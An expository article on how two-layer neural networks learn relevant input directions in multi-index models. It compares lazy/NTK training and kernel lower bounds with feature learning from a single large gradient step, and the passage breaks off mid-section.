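# How neural networks learn features when labels depend on a few input directions

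## Labels that depend on a few directions, and two ways a network can train

In supervised learning, a program receives n examples, each an input x paired with a label y, and has to predict the labels of new inputs. Each input is a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and d (the ambient dimension) is often in the thousands. But the label may depend on only a few combinations of these numbers. *Feature learning* is the process by which a neural network learns to compute those combinations during training.

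A general polynomial of degree 3 in 1,000 variables has about 168 million coefficients, and fitting it requires a comparable number of examples. If the polynomial depends on only three directions in the input space, it has 20 coefficients once those directions are known, so the difficulty lies in finding them.

### The data model

Theorists study this situation through the *multi-index model*:

$$y = g(Ux) + \text{noise}.$$

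Here U is a matrix with r rows and d columns, with r much smaller than d. Its rows are the relevant directions, which are unit vectors at right angles to one another. The product Ux lists the r coordinates of the input along those directions, and the *link function* g turns these r numbers into the label. When r = 1, the model is called a *single-index model*, and the label is $g(u \cdot x)$ for one unit vector u. Some versions, like the one in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026), put the noise inside the link function, which also covers cases such as randomly flipped yes/no labels.

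Most of the theory assumes standard Gaussian inputs, meaning that the coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. This distribution looks the same from every direction, so the inputs alone contain no information about U, which has to be learned from the labels. Real data are not like this, which matters when interpreting the theorems.

Four examples recur.

- **A single neuron.** The label is $y = \sigma(u \cdot x)$, where σ is a fixed nonlinear function such as the ReLU, $\sigma(t) = \max(0, t)$.
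- **Phase retrieval.** The label is $y = z^2$ with $z = u \cdot x$. Squaring destroys the sign, so u and −u produce identical labels and no method can tell them apart.
- **A polynomial of one direction.** A standard choice is $y = z^3 - 3z$, which turns out to be much harder than it looks.
- **A sparse parity.** The inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, and the label is the product of k hidden coordinates. Flipping any one of the k flips the label, yet knowing only k − 1 of them gives no help at all in predicting it.

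The individual rows of U are not identifiable in general, because rotating them within their span and undoing the rotation inside g leaves every label unchanged. The data can determine the span of the rows, called the *relevant subspace*. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, accordingly take r to be the smallest number of directions that reproduces the labels. When a model gives each direction a distinct role, one can also study whether each direction is recovered. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) tracks the recovery of each direction separately, up to a relabelling of the directions.

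### The network and its features

The standard test subject is a two-layer network with m neurons:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

Neuron $j$ takes the dot product of the input $x$ with its weight vector $w_j$, adds a bias $b_j$, and applies the activation function $σ$. The outputs $\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$ are the network's *features*. The second layer only combines them linearly, with weights $a_j$, so the first layer determines which input directions the network's output can depend on. The network has learned the relevant subspace when its vectors $w_j$ have turned towards it.

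Training starts from random weights. In a typical setup, used in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022), each $w_j$ is Gaussian with length about 1 and each $a_j$ is +1 or −1. The neurons come in pairs with equal $w_j$ and opposite $a_j$, so the network's output starts at exactly zero. Gradient descent then moves the weights step by step in the direction that most reduces the error on the training examples.

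The natural comparison is with methods that never change their features. In *kernel ridge regression* somebody fixes a list of features φ(x) before looking at any label, and then fits a linear combination of them, with a penalty λ on large coefficients. The solution needs only the inner products $K(x, x') = \phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')$, which make up the *kernel*. Write $K_n$ for the n × n table of kernel values between training inputs, and **y** for the list of training labels. The prediction at a new point is

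$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,K(x, x_i), \qquad c = (K_n + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}.$$

The predictor is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. Because it depends on the features only through K, the list φ(x) can be infinitely long.

In *random features*, the version closest to a neural network, we draw the first-layer weights $w_j$ at random, freeze them, and fit only the $a_j$. This is kernel ridge regression with the kernel $K(x,x') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \sigma(w_j \cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x')$. As the width $m$ grows, this average converges to its expectation over a random $w$.

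### When a trained network is still a kernel method

Freezing the first layer makes a network a kernel method. In the late 2010s, researchers were surprised to find that a network can become one even when gradient descent trains every weight.

Collect all the weights in one vector θ, with starting value θ₀, and expand the network to first order:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + (\theta - \theta_0) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

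The right-hand side is not linear in x, but it is linear in θ. It is therefore a linear model whose features are the gradients at the starting weights, and those are known before training begins. For the two-layer network, as Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, work out, the gradients come in two groups. The derivatives with respect to the $a_j$ are the random features $\sigma(w_j \cdot x)$. The derivatives with respect to the $w_j$ are the vectors $a_j\,\sigma'(w_j \cdot x)\,x$. The inner product of all these gradients at two inputs is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK). In the limit of infinite width, with normalised inputs, the first-layer part of it is

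$$K^{NT}(x,x') = \frac{x \cdot x'}{d}\;\mathbb{E}_w\big[\sigma'(w \cdot x)\,\sigma'(w \cdot x')\big].$$

The random w has no preferred direction, so this kernel depends only on the lengths of x and x' and the angle between them. It therefore treats the relevant directions the same as all others. Proofs that such kernels need very many examples start from this fact.

The expansion is worth something only if it stays accurate until training ends, and whether it does depends on scale. The clearest account is still the one that introduced the term *lazy training*, by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Take a model h(θ) whose output starts at zero and multiply the output by a large number α. To change the prediction by an amount of order 1, the weights now need to move by only about 1/α. The first-order term of the expansion contributes α × (1/α),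 which is of order 1. The second-order term contributes α × (1/α)², or 1/α, and vanishes as α grows. Chizat and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem: over any fixed training time the weights move by O(1/α), and the output stays within O(1/α) of the linearised model's output. For the square loss they also give a criterion that applies to any model. Training is lazy when

$$\kappa = \|h(\theta_0) - y^\star\| \cdot \frac{\|D^2h(\theta_0)\|}{\|Dh(\theta_0)\|^2} \ll 1,$$

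that is, when the distance from the initial output to the target $y^\star$, times the model's curvature in its weights, is small next to its squared slope. Nothing in the argument is special to neural networks, and nothing in it requires a large number of weights.

The effect of width depends on the factor $\alpha_m$ that multiplies the sum over the network's m neurons. To change the output by an amount of order 1, each neuron must move by about $1/(m\alpha_m)$. With $\alpha_m = 1/\sqrt{m}$, the usual choice in NTK theory, each neuron moves by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so a very wide network is lazy. With $\alpha_m = 1/m$, each neuron moves by an amount of order 1 however wide the network is. Training then has a different infinite-width limit, the *mean-field* limit, in which a partial differential equation describes how the distribution of neurons changes. Chizat and colleagues show that training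 becomes lazy whenever $m\alpha_m$ grows without bound as m increases, so $\alpha_m = 1/m$ is the borderline.

Misiakiewicz and Montanari use the single-neuron target to show how much depends on this factor. Let the label be $\sigma(u \cdot x)$ plus noise, with a smooth, bounded, strictly increasing σ. A single neuron trained by gradient descent learns this target from about d log d examples, but the linearised network cannot learn it from any number of examples polynomial in d. The theorem that very wide networks behave like their linearisations assumes the $1/\sqrt{m}$ factor, so these results do not imply that adding neurons always makes a network worse at learning a single neuron. Under the 1/m factor, Misiakiewicz and Montanari expect very wide networks to learn the same target from a number of examples proportional to d, though they support this with a partial argument and numerical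 solutions, not a full proof.

The two regimes are the ends of a continuous range. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) derives this range, without full rigour, by counting constraints on a three-layer linear network. The network has nine scales to choose, including the sizes of the initial weights and the gradients. Three requirements (the output must change at a rate independent of width, each layer's update must help reduce the loss, and no layer may be effectively frozen) remove six of these degrees of freedom, and keeping the hidden activations at a sensible size removes two more. The remaining one sets how far the hidden features move during training. The NTK is at one end of the range and μP, the "maximal update" parameterisation, is at the other. For networks with one hidden layer, μP coincides with the mean-field scaling. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) controls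 the regime explicitly with a parameter γ₀ in the scaling of a deep network's output. Training becomes lazy as γ₀ approaches 0 and is fully feature-learning at γ₀ = 1.

Increasing the size of the initial weights has the same effect as raising α. In a two-layer ReLU network, for example, doubling all the initial weights multiplies the output by four. Chizat and colleagues varied the initial scale of networks trained on labels that a three-neuron network had generated. When the initial weights were small, the trained neurons turned to the three true directions, but when they were large, the neurons barely moved and the network still fitted the training data almost perfectly. In 100 dimensions, the error on new data rose steadily with the initial scale until it levelled off at the linearised model's error.

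They also found that standard image-recognition networks did worse when trained lazily. That result is weaker evidence about learning directions, because nobody knows the relevant subspace of an image data set, or whether it has one. But in practice, the NTK often does better than the network itself for plain fully connected networks of realistic width.

The word "lazy" can also mislead, because the hidden layer as a whole does move in the NTK regime. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) points out that although the change in each neuron's activation goes to zero as width grows, the combined change over the layer does not. If each of the $m$ activations changes by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, the vector of changes has length of order 1. But the activation vector itself has length of order $\sqrt{m}$, so the relative change, which determines whether the linear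 approximation holds, still goes to zero.

### Overlap, and where a random start leaves a neuron

To say how well a neuron has found a direction, theorists use the *overlap*, the cosine of the angle between its weight vector w and the relevant direction u:

$$\rho = \frac{w \cdot u}{\|w\|}.$$

An overlap of 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means a right angle. When the sign of u cannot be identified, as in phase retrieval, the absolute value of ρ measures alignment.

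A random start leaves the overlap very small. If w is a random unit vector, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The overlap with u is the coordinate of w along u, so its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$. That is about 0.03 for d = 1,000, an angle of roughly 88 degrees, and 0.001 for d = 1,000,000. Extra neurons help only a little, since the best of 1,000 independent random neurons in 1,000 dimensions has an overlap of about 0.1.

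*Weak recovery* means reaching an overlap that stays above some positive constant as d grows, whereas the overlap of a random guess shrinks with d. *Strong recovery* means reaching an overlap close to 1. The constant in weak recovery may be modest. In their simulations, Montanari and Wang count a run as a success once the overlap passes 1/2. For several directions, the corresponding quantity is the smallest singular value of the r × r matrix of overlaps between an estimated subspace and the true one. If this value stays above a positive constant, the estimate has missed no relevant direction.

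The *sample complexity* of a method is the number of examples n it needs to reach such a goal, usually stated as a power of d. With d = 1,000, d, d² and d³ are a thousand, a million and a billion examples. These statements leave out constant factors and often logarithms of d, and the omitted factors can be large at realistic sizes.

### Hermite polynomials and the oldest estimators

How hard a link function is depends on its make-up by degree, and for Gaussian inputs the right building blocks are the *Hermite polynomials*. The first four are

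$$He_0(z) = 1,\quad He_1(z) = z,\quad He_2(z) = z^2 - 1,\quad He_3(z) = z^3 - 3z.$$

If z is a standard normal variable, any two different Hermite polynomials of z are uncorrelated, and $He_k(z)^2$ averages k!. Dividing $He_k$ by $\sqrt{k!}$ gives a normalised version $h_k$ whose square averages 1. Any reasonable link function is a weighted sum of the $h_k$. The phase retrieval link is $z^2 = He_2(z) + 1$, which has no degree-1 part. The cube is $z^3 = He_3(z) + 3\,He_1(z)$, which does have one. The example $z^3 - 3z$ is $He_3$ alone.

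Hermite polynomials earn their place through one identity. If the unit vectors w and u have overlap ρ, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_k(w \cdot x)\,h_k(u \cdot x)\big] = \rho^k,$$

and pieces of different degree have correlation zero. At a random start in 1,000 dimensions, a neuron's correlation with the label is thus about 0.03 through a degree-1 piece, 0.001 through a degree-2 piece, and 0.00003 through a degree-3 piece. The lowest degree present in the link function, its *information exponent*, accordingly governs how long simple gradient methods take to get going.

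Statisticians studied labels that depend on a few input directions long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. Bruna and Hsu trace index models back to the 1960s, and a subfield called *sufficient dimension reduction* looks for a few linear combinations of the inputs that keep all the information about the label. One of the simplest estimators, which David Brillinger studied in 1982, averages $y_i x_i$ over the examples. For Gaussian inputs and a single-index model, integration by parts shows that this average tends to $\mathbb{E}[g'(z)]\,u$, a multiple of the hidden direction. When $\mathbb{E}[g'(z)]$ is not zero, as with any strictly increasing g, well over d examples are enough to estimate the direction. In phase retrieval, $g'(z) = 2z$ averages to zero, so the estimator returns only noise.

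Ker-Chau Li's *principal Hessian directions* (1992) use the degree-2 part of the function instead of the degree-1 part. The method averages the matrix $y_i(x_i x_i^T - I)$ over the examples and takes the leading eigenvectors of the average. For phase retrieval the average tends to $2uu^T$, whose leading eigenvector is $u$, and a number of examples proportional to $d$ again suffices. Both estimators fail on $z^3 - 3z$, which has neither a degree-1 nor a degree-2 part.

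A year earlier, Li had published *inverse regression*, which studies how the inputs are distributed given the label, rather than how the label varies with the input. For Gaussian inputs, the statistics of x given y change with y only inside the relevant subspace. Inverse regression can therefore reveal directions that an average of label times input misses. The idea has reappeared in recent work on how networks get past the information exponent.

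### How few examples could possibly be enough

If computing time is ignored, the number of examples needed to find the subspace up to an error ε is of order $dr/\varepsilon^2$, according to Bruna and Hsu. The argument uses a grid over all r-dimensional subspaces, fine enough that every subspace lies within ε of some grid point. The estimate is the grid point under which the observed labels are most likely. Specifying a subspace takes roughly dr numbers, so the grid has on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^{dr}$ points. The number of examples needed to single out one candidate grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so dr enters as a factor rather than an exponent. For d = 1,000 and r = 3, this means some thousands of examples, with a constant that depends on the link function and the noise.

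Montanari and Wang note that a two-layer network with bounded weights that minimises the training loss has an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ on a multi-index target, so a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough for networks too. The bound does not show that gradient descent reaches this minimiser. Conversely, for a generic even single-index link function, no estimator achieves weak recovery when $n/d$ is below some constant.

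Sparse parities in principle need even fewer examples, because their relevant directions must be coordinate axes. There are about 166 million ways to choose 3 coordinates out of 1,000, so identifying the right three takes about 27 bits. Each noiseless label gives at most one bit, so about 30 to 40 examples would in principle be enough.

The drawback of this method is its search, which has to compute a likelihood for every point on the grid. For a single direction in 1,000 dimensions and an error of 0.1, the grid has on the order of $10^{1000}$ points.

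## Proofs that fixed features need many examples

Fitting a kernel method means solving a linear system in n unknowns, with no search over directions, but it needs more examples. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) worked out how many it needs when the inputs have no preferred direction.

The inputs are uniform on the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, which for large $d$ behaves almost like the standard Gaussian. The label is $f_\star(x)$ plus noise, where $f_\star$ can be any function with finite variance. The kernel can be any *rotation-invariant* one, meaning that rotating both inputs together leaves its value unchanged. On the sphere, every such kernel has the form $K(x,x') = h(x \cdot x'/d)$. This includes the kernels of infinitely wide random-features and tangent models, and the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network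 of any depth whose weights start as independent Gaussians with mean zero.

### What a kernel learns at a given sample size

Split the target into pieces by degree, $f_\star = f_0 + f_1 + f_2 + \dots$, where $f_k$ is a polynomial of degree k that is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. If the target depends on one direction, these are, for large d, the Hermite pieces of the link function. Now let n lie between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, with a margin of some small power of d at each end. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that kernel ridge regression then has error

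$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_\star(x) - \hat f(x))^2\big] \approx \sum_{k>\ell} \mathbb{E}\big[f_k(x)^2\big],$$

provided that the kernel gives some weight to each degree up to ℓ and the penalty λ is not too large. The predictor has learned every piece up to degree ℓ and nothing of the others.

The lower bound covers every function of the form $\sum_i c_i K(x,x_i)$, even with coefficients $c_i$ chosen using full knowledge of $f_\star$, so cleaner labels, a better-tuned penalty or any other way of fitting the kernel would not help. It also applies to each target separately, whereas older worst-case bounds showed only that some function in a large class is hard, so a particular target could still be easy.

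Take a link function that Misiakiewicz and Montanari use in simulations:

$$g(z) = \sqrt{0.4}\,He_1(z) + \sqrt{0.2}\,He_2(z) + \sqrt{1/120}\,He_4(z).$$

Its variance is 1, with 0.4 at degree 1, 0.4 at degree 2 and 0.2 at degree 4. A kernel's error is 0.6 with between d and d² examples, and 0.2 with between d² and d⁴. Going from d² to d³ examples doesn't reduce the error because none of the variance is at degree 3. The error approaches zero only beyond d⁴ examples, which is a trillion in 1,000 dimensions. The link $z^3 - 3z$ has all its variance at degree 3, so a kernel does no better than always predicting zero until the number of examples is close to d³.

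The powers of d omit a factor of 1/k!, which matters in practice. There are about $d^k/k!$ independent polynomials of degree k, and the step at which a kernel learns them is near that many examples. In 1,000 dimensions, the degree-3 step is therefore near 167 million examples rather than a billion. At the step itself, the error can rise before it falls if the penalty is small and either the noise or the part of the target that the kernel cannot yet learn is large.

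### The count

The degree-k components of functions on the sphere form a vector space of dimension $D_k$, which is about $d^k/k!$. Rotating a function in this space gives another function in it, and a rotation-invariant kernel must give both the same weight. The kernel's total weight at degree k stays constant as d grows, so each independent function gets about $1/D_k$ of it. For example, $He_4(u \cdot x)$, where u is the true direction, gets no more weight than $He_4(v \cdot x)$ for any other direction v, or than a function of the same variance such as $x_1x_2x_3x_4$.

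With 100 variables there are 1 constant, 100 linear terms, 5,050 quadratic terms, 171,700 cubic terms and 4,421,275 quartic terms, which makes 4,598,126 independent polynomials of degree at most 4. (On the sphere the squares of the coordinates add up to a constant, so only 4,592,975 of these remain independent.) If the target is a degree-4 polynomial of one direction, 104 numbers describe it, 5 for the coefficients and 99 for the direction. The kernel still needs on the order of 4.6 million examples to learn it, because the number it needs grows with the count of all the polynomials.

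Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, give the cleanest version of the step from this count to a lower bound. The predictor is a combination of the n functions $K(\cdot, x_i)$, so its degree-k part lies in a subspace S of dimension at most n, inside a space of dimension $D_k$. The training inputs have no preferred direction, and therefore S has none either. Averaged over the draw of the inputs, projecting onto S must then multiply every degree-k function by the same factor β. The trace of a projection equals the dimension of the subspace, so $\beta D_k \le n$. On average the predictor can capture at most a fraction $n/D_k$ of the variance of $f_k$, and adding up the degrees gives

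$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \sum_{k} \mathbb{E}\big[f_k(x)^2\big]\,\Big(1 - \frac{n}{D_k}\Big)_+,$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Nothing here requires d to be large. For inputs on the sphere in 100 dimensions, the following table shows the largest share of the target's variance at each degree that any rotation-invariant kernel can learn.

| Examples | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | Degree 5 |
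|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no limit | 5.8% | 0.23% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | no limit | 58% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | no limit | no limit | 23% | 1.1% |

This argument does not depend on the number of relevant directions. A kernel does as badly on a quartic of one direction as on a quartic that involves all 100 coordinates.

Showing that ridge regression reaches the bound takes a separate argument, which Misiakiewicz and Montanari sketch by splitting the kernel matrix $K_n$ by degree. The part from degrees up to ℓ has rank of order $d^\ell$, far below n, and its nonzero eigenvalues are at least of order $n/d^\ell$, which grows with d. Fitting these degrees is like ordinary regression with many more examples than unknowns. The part from higher degrees is close to γI, a multiple of the identity matrix. For two random inputs, $x \cdot x'/d$ is only about $1/\sqrt d$, and a degree-k term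 raises it to the power k, so the high-degree terms are close to zero between different training inputs.

Adding γI to the kernel matrix has the same effect as increasing the penalty from λ to λ + γ. The method is therefore regularised even when λ = 0. Its predictor is then the best degree-ℓ approximation plus narrow spikes at the training inputs. The spikes make the predictor fit the training labels exactly, including their noise, and add almost nothing to the error elsewhere.

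### Neurons in place of examples

The same staircase limits networks of finite width, even with unlimited data. Ghorbani and colleagues show that random features with m neurons, for m between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, can fit only the target's pieces up to degree ℓ. Tangent features, the gradients with respect to the first-layer weights, reach degree ℓ + 1 with the same number of neurons because they have md trainable parameters, while random features have m. With equal numbers of parameters, the two perform equally well. To learn a degree-3 piece in 1,000 dimensions, random features need on the order of a billion neurons and tangent features about a million, which gives both about a billion parameters.

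The same rule holds for neurons and examples because $\sigma(w \cdot x)$ is symmetric in $w$ and $x$. The training inputs $x_i$ play the same role in a kernel predictor as the random weights $w_j$ do in a random-features model. Ghorbani and colleagues deduce the kernel lower bound from the random-features bound in one line, by replacing the weights with the inputs.

When the number of neurons m and the number of examples n are both limited, the smaller one determines the error. Ghorbani and colleagues conjectured this for random features, and Misiakiewicz and Montanari state it as a theorem for m and n well separated from each other and from whole powers of d. For tangent features, their notes show that a finite network has the same error as an infinitely wide one if md exceeds n by a factor of some power of log d, so adding more neurons beyond that doesn't change the error.

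Simulations at modest dimension agree with the theory. Ghorbani and colleagues fitted random features to a quadratic function of all the coordinates, in 20 to 100 dimensions, and did no better than predicting a constant. Tangent features learned the quadratic in 30 and 50 dimensions, but did no better than a constant on the cubic $\sum_i (x_i^3 - 3x_i)$. They then used their knowledge of the target to place the first-layer weights along the coordinate axes, and fitted only the second layer. This brought the error on the cubic well below that of the constant predictor. So the network class contains good approximations that the linearised models miss, though this experiment does not show that gradient descent would find them.

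These runs used the activation $\max(t - 0.5, 0)$ because random ReLU features without biases cannot fit a cubic piece at any width. The plain ReLU is a linear function plus an even function, so it has no odd pieces above degree 1.

### One neuron against a kernel

Showing that trained networks have an advantage also requires a proof that some network succeeds. In the simplest case, the target is a single neuron $\sigma(u \cdot x)$ with a bounded, increasing σ, and one neuron trained by gradient descent learns it from about d log d examples. The theorem that Ghorbani and colleagues use for this gives a prediction error of order $(d \log d)/n$. For d = 1,000, d log d is about 7,000, which is not far above the order of d examples that any method needs to recover the direction. *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (2025) proves this lower bound for inputs on the sphere.

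σ is bounded and not constant, so it is not a polynomial and has nonzero Hermite components at arbitrarily high degrees. If the number of examples is any fixed power of d, a kernel method misses the components above some degree, and its error stays above a positive constant.

How large a constant depends on the neuron. Let σ(t) = 2Φ(t) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For two directions with overlap ρ,

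$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(w \cdot x)\,\sigma(u \cdot x)\big] = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2},$$

and the coefficient of $\rho^k$ in this expression is the variance of σ at degree k. Degree 1 holds 95.5% of the total, degree 3 holds 4.0% and degree 5 holds 0.4%. A kernel with between d and d³ examples is therefore left with an error of 4.5% of the label's variance, and with between d³ and d⁵ examples about 0.5%. The theorem is correct, but on this neuron plain linear regression already does most of the work. Steeper neurons are harder for kernels. In the limit of a step function, degree 1 holds only 64% of the variance, so 36% remains until n reaches about d³, and 26% from there to d⁵.

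The comparison also favors the network, because the correct σ and the correct number of directions are built in. It isolates what a neuron gains by being able to change direction, but gives little evidence about training a wide network on an unknown link function. For smooth bounded functions of several directions, Ghorbani and colleagues showed that kernels fail and that a network with a fixed number of neurons can represent the target, but they acknowledged that they knew of no general proof that gradient descent finds such a network.

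Yehudai and Shamir proved a related separation at about the same time. They show that random features have constant error on some single neuron unless the number of features, or the size of their coefficients, is exponential in d. Their result covers far larger widths, but it lets an adversary pick the neuron after seeing the random weights. The bound of Ghorbani and colleagues applies to any direction fixed beforehand.

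### How far the bounds reach

Rotation invariance is a real restriction. The kernel of a convolutional network, for example, treats neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones, so the theorem does not cover it. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) drops the assumption and bounds every kernel, at the price of a weaker kind of statement. Consider the sparse parities over k out of d coordinates. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ of them, and any two are uncorrelated. The n functions $K(\cdot, x_i)$ span a space of dimension at most n, which can contain on average only a fraction $n/\binom{d}{k}$ of each parity. A kernel method that achieves mean squared error ε on all the parities thus needs

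$$n \ge (1-\varepsilon)\binom{d}{k}.$$

For k = 3, d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 150 million examples, while a few dozen contain enough information to identify the parity.

The bound holds even if the kernel method may choose its training inputs in advance, which makes the problem easy for other algorithms. With noiseless labels, such an algorithm can request the labels of any point and of the 1,000 points that differ from it in one coordinate. The label flips only when one of the three relevant coordinates changes, so 1,001 examples are enough to identify the parity. The 2025 bound doesn't show that any particular parity is hard, because for each parity there is a kernel that learns it immediately, the one whose only feature is that parity. The bound of Ghorbani and colleagues does hold for each target, because the kernels it covers are rotation invariant.

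The assumption on the inputs matters at least as much. The degree limit holds for inputs drawn uniformly from the ±1 vectors as well as from the sphere, according to *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025). Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021) show in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* that the limit weakens when the inputs vary most along the directions that determine the label, because a smaller effective dimension then replaces d.

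The lower bounds concern the prediction error of a kernel fixed in advance. A kernel predictor that predicts poorly may still contain information about the relevant directions. The *average gradient outer product* (AGOP) can extract this information by taking the outer product of the fitted predictor's input gradient with itself and averaging over the data. The leading eigenvectors of the resulting d × d matrix estimate the relevant directions. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that the method works for multi-index models. *Recursive feature machines* fit a kernel, use the AGOP to stretch the inputs along the directions it finds, and fit again. Because the labels now shape the kernel, the lower bounds for fixed features no longer apply.

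Abedsoltan and colleagues show that this adaptation also has a limit. Their inputs come in K clusters and have 2K coordinates. The first K coordinates identify the cluster exactly, and the other K are independent standard Gaussians. In cluster c, the label is g applied to the c-th Gaussian coordinate, where g is a bounded, non-constant Lipschitz function shared by all clusters. The label therefore depends on one direction within each cluster, and that direction differs between clusters.

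Even the exact AGOP of the target does not help. Averaged over clusters, it puts equal weight on all K Gaussian coordinates and none on the coordinates that identify the cluster, so a kernel that uses it alone does not distinguish the Gaussian coordinate that matters from the others. Adding a multiple of the identity to the AGOP restores the cluster coordinates, but the kernel is still rotation-invariant among the K Gaussian ones, and the same polynomial-counting argument applies with K in place of d. With any number of examples polynomial in K, the error stays above a positive constant.

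A two-layer ReLU network that minimises the training error under a cap on the size of its weights learns the target from on the order of K⁷ examples, or 10 million for ten clusters. This is a proven upper bound, and networks may need far fewer. The theorem also assumes that the minimiser has been found, and does not show that gradient descent can find it.

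## Proofs about one large gradient step

A full training run is hard to analyse because each neuron's movement soon depends on what all the others have learned. At the first gradient step, though, the weights are still random and independent of the data, so theorists can write down the average gradient explicitly. Damian and colleagues did this in 2022 and found that one large enough step moves the first-layer weights into the relevant subspace. Fitting the second layer then learns polynomials that kernels cannot learn from the same number of examples.

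### What the first gradient contains

Take a two-layer ReLU network with zero biases and the paired start described earlier, so that its output is zero on every input. The prediction error on an example is then just the label with its sign flipped. For the squared loss, the gradient with respect to neuron j's weights, averaged over all possible inputs (the *population gradient*), is

$$\nabla_{w_j} L = -2a_j\,\mathbb{E}\big[y\,x\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\big].$$

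For the ReLU, σ′(t) is 1 when t is positive and 0 otherwise, so the neuron averages label times input over the half of the inputs that activate it.

To see where this average points, expand σ′ in Hermite polynomials. The expansion begins $\sigma'(t) = \tfrac12 + t/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and continues with terms of degree 3 and higher. For a unit weight vector w, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,x\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[yx] + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\big(Hw + \mathbb{E}[y]\,w\big) + \dots$$

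Here H is the *average Hessian*, the d × d matrix of second derivatives of the target $f_\star(x) = g(Ux)$, averaged over the inputs. Integration by parts gives $H = \mathbb{E}[y(xx^T - I)]$, the matrix that Li's method of principal Hessian directions estimates. The vector $\mathbb{E}[yx]$ is the limit of Brillinger's estimator. The first gradient therefore contains both classical estimators.

The target depends only on the input's projection onto the relevant subspace, so the target's gradient and the columns of its Hessian lie in that subspace. Therefore, $\mathbb{E}[yx]$ and $Hw$ also lie in it. The term $\mathbb{E}[y]\,w$ does not, but subtracting the mean label removes it.

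Of the two useful terms, $\mathbb{E}[yx]$ has length of order 1 and is the same for every neuron, while $Hw$ has length of order $1/\sqrt d$ and differs from neuron to neuron. $Hw$ is smaller because a random $w$ has an overlap of order $1/\sqrt d$ with each relevant direction. The remaining terms are of order $1/d$, and part of them points along $w$, outside the relevant subspace.

In phase retrieval, $\mathbb{E}[yx]$ is zero and $Hw = 2\rho u$, where ρ is the neuron's initial overlap with the hidden direction u. Every neuron's gradient therefore points along u, and ρ determines only its sign and length. For the label $y = z_1z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the input's coordinates along two relevant directions, H swaps w's coordinates along these directions. A neuron with coordinates (0.03, −0.01) moves along (−0.01, 0.03), and the updates of different neurons span the plane. For the label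 $y = z^3 - 3z$, $\mathbb{E}[yx]$ and $Hw$ are both zero.

### One step, then a linear fit

Damian and colleagues turn this expansion into a training algorithm with four stages.

1. **Remove the linear part of the labels.** The algorithm computes the average label α and the average β of $y_ix_i$, and replaces each label by $y_i - \alpha - \beta\cdot x_i$. Otherwise the order-1 vector $\mathbb{E}[yx]$ would swamp $Hw$ and push all the neurons along a single line.
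2. **Take one large step on the first layer.** The step size η is about $\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, which turns a gradient of length $1/\sqrt d$ into a weight vector of length about 1. Weight decay of strength 1/η, applied in the same step, cancels the initial weights exactly. Neuron j ends up at approximately $2\eta a_jHw_j/\sqrt{2\pi}$.
3. **Redraw the biases** from a standard normal distribution, because ReLU features without biases cannot fit a general polynomial.
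4. **Fit the second layer** by gradient descent with weight decay, which amounts to ridge regression. The final prediction adds α + β · x back.

After the second stage, the network is a random-features model whose random weights lie almost entirely inside the relevant subspace. The polynomial count from the previous section still applies with r in place of d, so the last stage needs on the order of $r^p$ features to fit a polynomial of degree p, however large d is.

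The first-layer step needs more data. The gradient computed from n examples differs from the population gradient by a random vector of length about $\sqrt{d/n}$, while the signal $Hw$ has length about $1/\sqrt d$. The signal is larger only when n exceeds d². Damian and colleagues prove that the whole algorithm learns a degree-p polynomial of r directions from about

$$n \approx d^2r + d\,r^p$$

examples and with about $r^p$ neurons, ignoring logarithms and a factor κ that measures how weak the weakest direction in H is. For d = 1,000, r = 3 and p = 4, the first term is 3 million and the second is 81,000. A rotation-invariant kernel needs around 42 billion. The second term overtakes the first only from degree 8 onwards, and fresh examples for the second layer reduce it from $d\,r^p$ to $r^p$.

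The theorem requires H to have full rank r, so that $Hw$ can point in every relevant direction. The target $z_1^2 + z_2^3 - 3z_2$ fails this condition because the second direction does not appear in H. A lower bound discussed later shows that methods that only average the label times a function of the input need some condition of this kind. Even when H has full rank, a direction that barely appears in it increases the error bound, which contains κ raised to a power that grows with the degree.

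### A test in ten dimensions, and a second task

Damian and colleagues tested the theorem on a target that depends on one direction,

$$f_\star(x) = \tfrac12 He_2(x_1) + \tfrac{1}{4\sqrt3}He_4(x_1),$$

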